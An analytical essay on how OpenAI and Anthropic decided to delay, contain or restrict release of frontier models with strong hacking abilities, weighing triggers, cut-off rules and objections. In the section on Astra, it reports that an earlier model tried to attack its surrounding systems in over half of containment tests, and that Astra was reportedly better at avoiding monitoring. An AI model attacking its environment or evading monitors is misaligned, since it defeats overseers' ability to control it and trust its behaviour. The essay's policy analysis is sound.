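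In his essay on log-perplexity for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers jointly commit to a limit based on log-perplexity and other measurements of the model, instead of on a forecast of harm. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would have to define "well enough" beforehand as a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. After reaching the milestone, they would agree on the next limit and milestone.

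A limit of this kind has two advantages over a company's own trigger. Developers can apply it during pretraining, before the model has had much chance to do harm. And because everyone stops at the same point, no company falls behind its competitors by stopping. The milestone also ties the length of the delay to progress in safety, whereas a fixed six-week wait ends regardless of that progress.

But the limit would share the weaknesses of log-perplexity described earlier, such as missing gains from reinforcement learning. It would therefore have to include tests of hacking and other dangerous abilities, as "other measurements" suggests. Pachocki also doesn't explain how to bring in a developer who refuses to take part, and the first to refuse would gain the most from everyone else's restraint.

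### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra shows a "cannot rule out" trigger in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The tests were still under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Some later coverage omitted this distinction. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, although OpenAI wrote that day only that the model might present one.

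Although the finding was uncertain, OpenAI applied much the same controls that a firm finding would have required. It moved work on Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored every use of the model that involved tools. It stopped any internal work that didn't yet meet the new standard. It also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

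OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research from these measures and estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 18 August, a significant share of the work on Astra was still waiting for a secure environment, with safety research first in the queue. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected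 browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

On the same day, OpenAI judged that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had also built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

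The release began two days later. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and promised defenders wider access afterwards. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better at avoiding monitoring than earlier models. That makes the clean record in the tests somewhat less reassuring, since OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to catch a model that behaves differently in real use. Before the end of the month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026).

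The trigger of 7 August was right, since full testing confirmed the danger 25 days later, but it came late. Astra already existed and staff were already working with it, some in environments that OpenAI then judged too weak. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, so the lead time was close to zero. The company had treated a model as High in hacking ability, one level below Critical, since February. If it had made a forecast then, with a safety margin for the months of engineering that followed, it might have had the secure environments ready before they were needed for Astra.

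### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic had faced a similar choice with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make the model generally available. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* quotes the model's safety documentation, which attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". According to Mint, Anthropic reported that the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Axios reported that Mythos could also write programs to exploit the flaws it found.

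Anthropic gave early access to Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that could use it to repair software. The participants included Apple, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike, and Anthropic's competitor Google. In June, after a staged release of about two months, Anthropic made a safer version of Mythos available to the public. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative.

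A model can also stay unreleased for ordinary reasons. When Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. That same week, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was pausing training at about that time, but the contrast doesn't show which company was right, since their models, safeguards, and recent accidents differed.

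Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November to January, came much earlier in a model's life. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Under the cut-off rule, this means a company can spend time lowering p before the model exists instead of taking it as given. Anthropic used the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters, move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and continue repairing its own systems, where it had already fixed over 18,000 security problems, as Mathur reported. Business Today also mentions a delay in pretraining "a recent model" to strengthen security, but doesn't make clear whether it was the same delay.

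In each decision, the company relied on some measurements but had to forecast the rest.

| Decision | What the company had measured | What it had to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Severe flaws that the model found in widely used software | Damage from a public release, and how quickly defenders could make repairs |
| Astra, 7 August | Strong preliminary hacking results | The result of the full tests |
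| Astra, 1 September | Hacking ability, refusals, and conduct in tests | Whether the safeguards would hold against real attackers, and whether the model would behave as well in real use |
| Next Claude model, November | Weaknesses in Anthropic's own security | Everything about the model |

Better tests would help with the forecast of 7 August but wouldn't remove the need for the others. On 1 September, for instance, OpenAI knew a great deal about Astra's ability but still had to predict how determined its attackers would be. The delay of the next Claude model relied least on measurement. Anthropic hasn't published a probability of harm for that model or a trigger for the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether six weeks was the right length.

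### Objections and replies

Containment may most hurt people who are trying to make software safer. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also warned customers that its monitors might interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security.

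C should include this loss. If defenders would have used the model to prevent $2 billion of damage during the delay, the cost of containment in the invented example triples to $3 billion and the cut-off rises from 1.25% to 3.75%. If early access for trusted defenders recovers three-quarters of that benefit, the cut-off is about 1.9%. Programmes such as Glasswing therefore answer much of the objection, but not all of it. They help Apple and Google more than a small hospital, which has to wait for someone else to fix its software. They can also hurt a government that keeps software flaws secret so it can use them for hacking. Mint points out that Glasswing could disarm many of America's cyber-weapons.

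Containing one model achieves little if attackers can soon use a competitor's. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, the head of a security company said that open-weight models already had similar abilities, so restrictions on legitimate customers only made defense harder. His company sells security products, and he gave no test results. The estimates described earlier put the open-weight lag at four to seven months, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about the newest models. Still, the arrival of an equivalent model lowers r. If one appears halfway through the period of danger, containment averts about 40% of the loss instead of 80%, and the cut-off doubles to 2.5%.

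Some developers take fewer precautions than the companies that hold models back. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests, and Transformer observed that this strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners too. The conditions about rivals in Anthropic's policy reflect a similar worry about stopping alone. That worry is reasonable for a long pause by one company, but much weaker for a delay of a few weeks or a limited release, which barely changes who leads the industry and can give defenders a head start.

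Others object that short delays are too small to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits of AI are large. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control far more capable systems. Testing current models can't settle this, but Lifland is right that a six-week delay is justified only by what it achieves, such as better security for the weights, since six weeks is too short to solve alignment.

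The hardest objection to answer is that the companies control these decisions. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that the companies had spent more than a year urging everyone else to adopt safeguards without doing so themselves. Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where the law doesn't let the manufacturer be the only judge of safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's claim that it improves the industry by example, because its race to build better models also encourages rivals to race.

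OpenAI has promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and says a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee decisions about whether its protections are sufficient. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing and to let regulators block training, internal use or release. Outside testing helps only if the testers see the results in time and someone other than the company can act on them. Until a law ensures both, a company that would bear 5% of the loss still chooses the cut-off for everyone else.

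Warnings about a model can also serve as advertising. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release its language model GPT-2 because it could generate convincing fake news. Some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released GPT-2 later that year, and neither GPT-2 nor its far more powerful successors caused a catastrophe. Anthropic stood to gain from describing Mythos as too powerful to release. It covered the first $100 million of Glasswing's costs but planned to charge participants five times the price of its previous model afterwards. Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director when it withheld GPT-2, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favor.

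The evidence of danger was much better for Mythos than for GPT-2. Software makers could check the flaws Mythos found, and a competitor joined the effort to repair them. A company's commercial motives are a good reason to demand evidence of this kind, though they don't make its warning false. The harmless release of GPT-2 doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. In the invented example above, 12 out of 13 warnings were false and the company was still right to act on them. But it is reasonable to ask whether OpenAI's concern justified a delay of several months.
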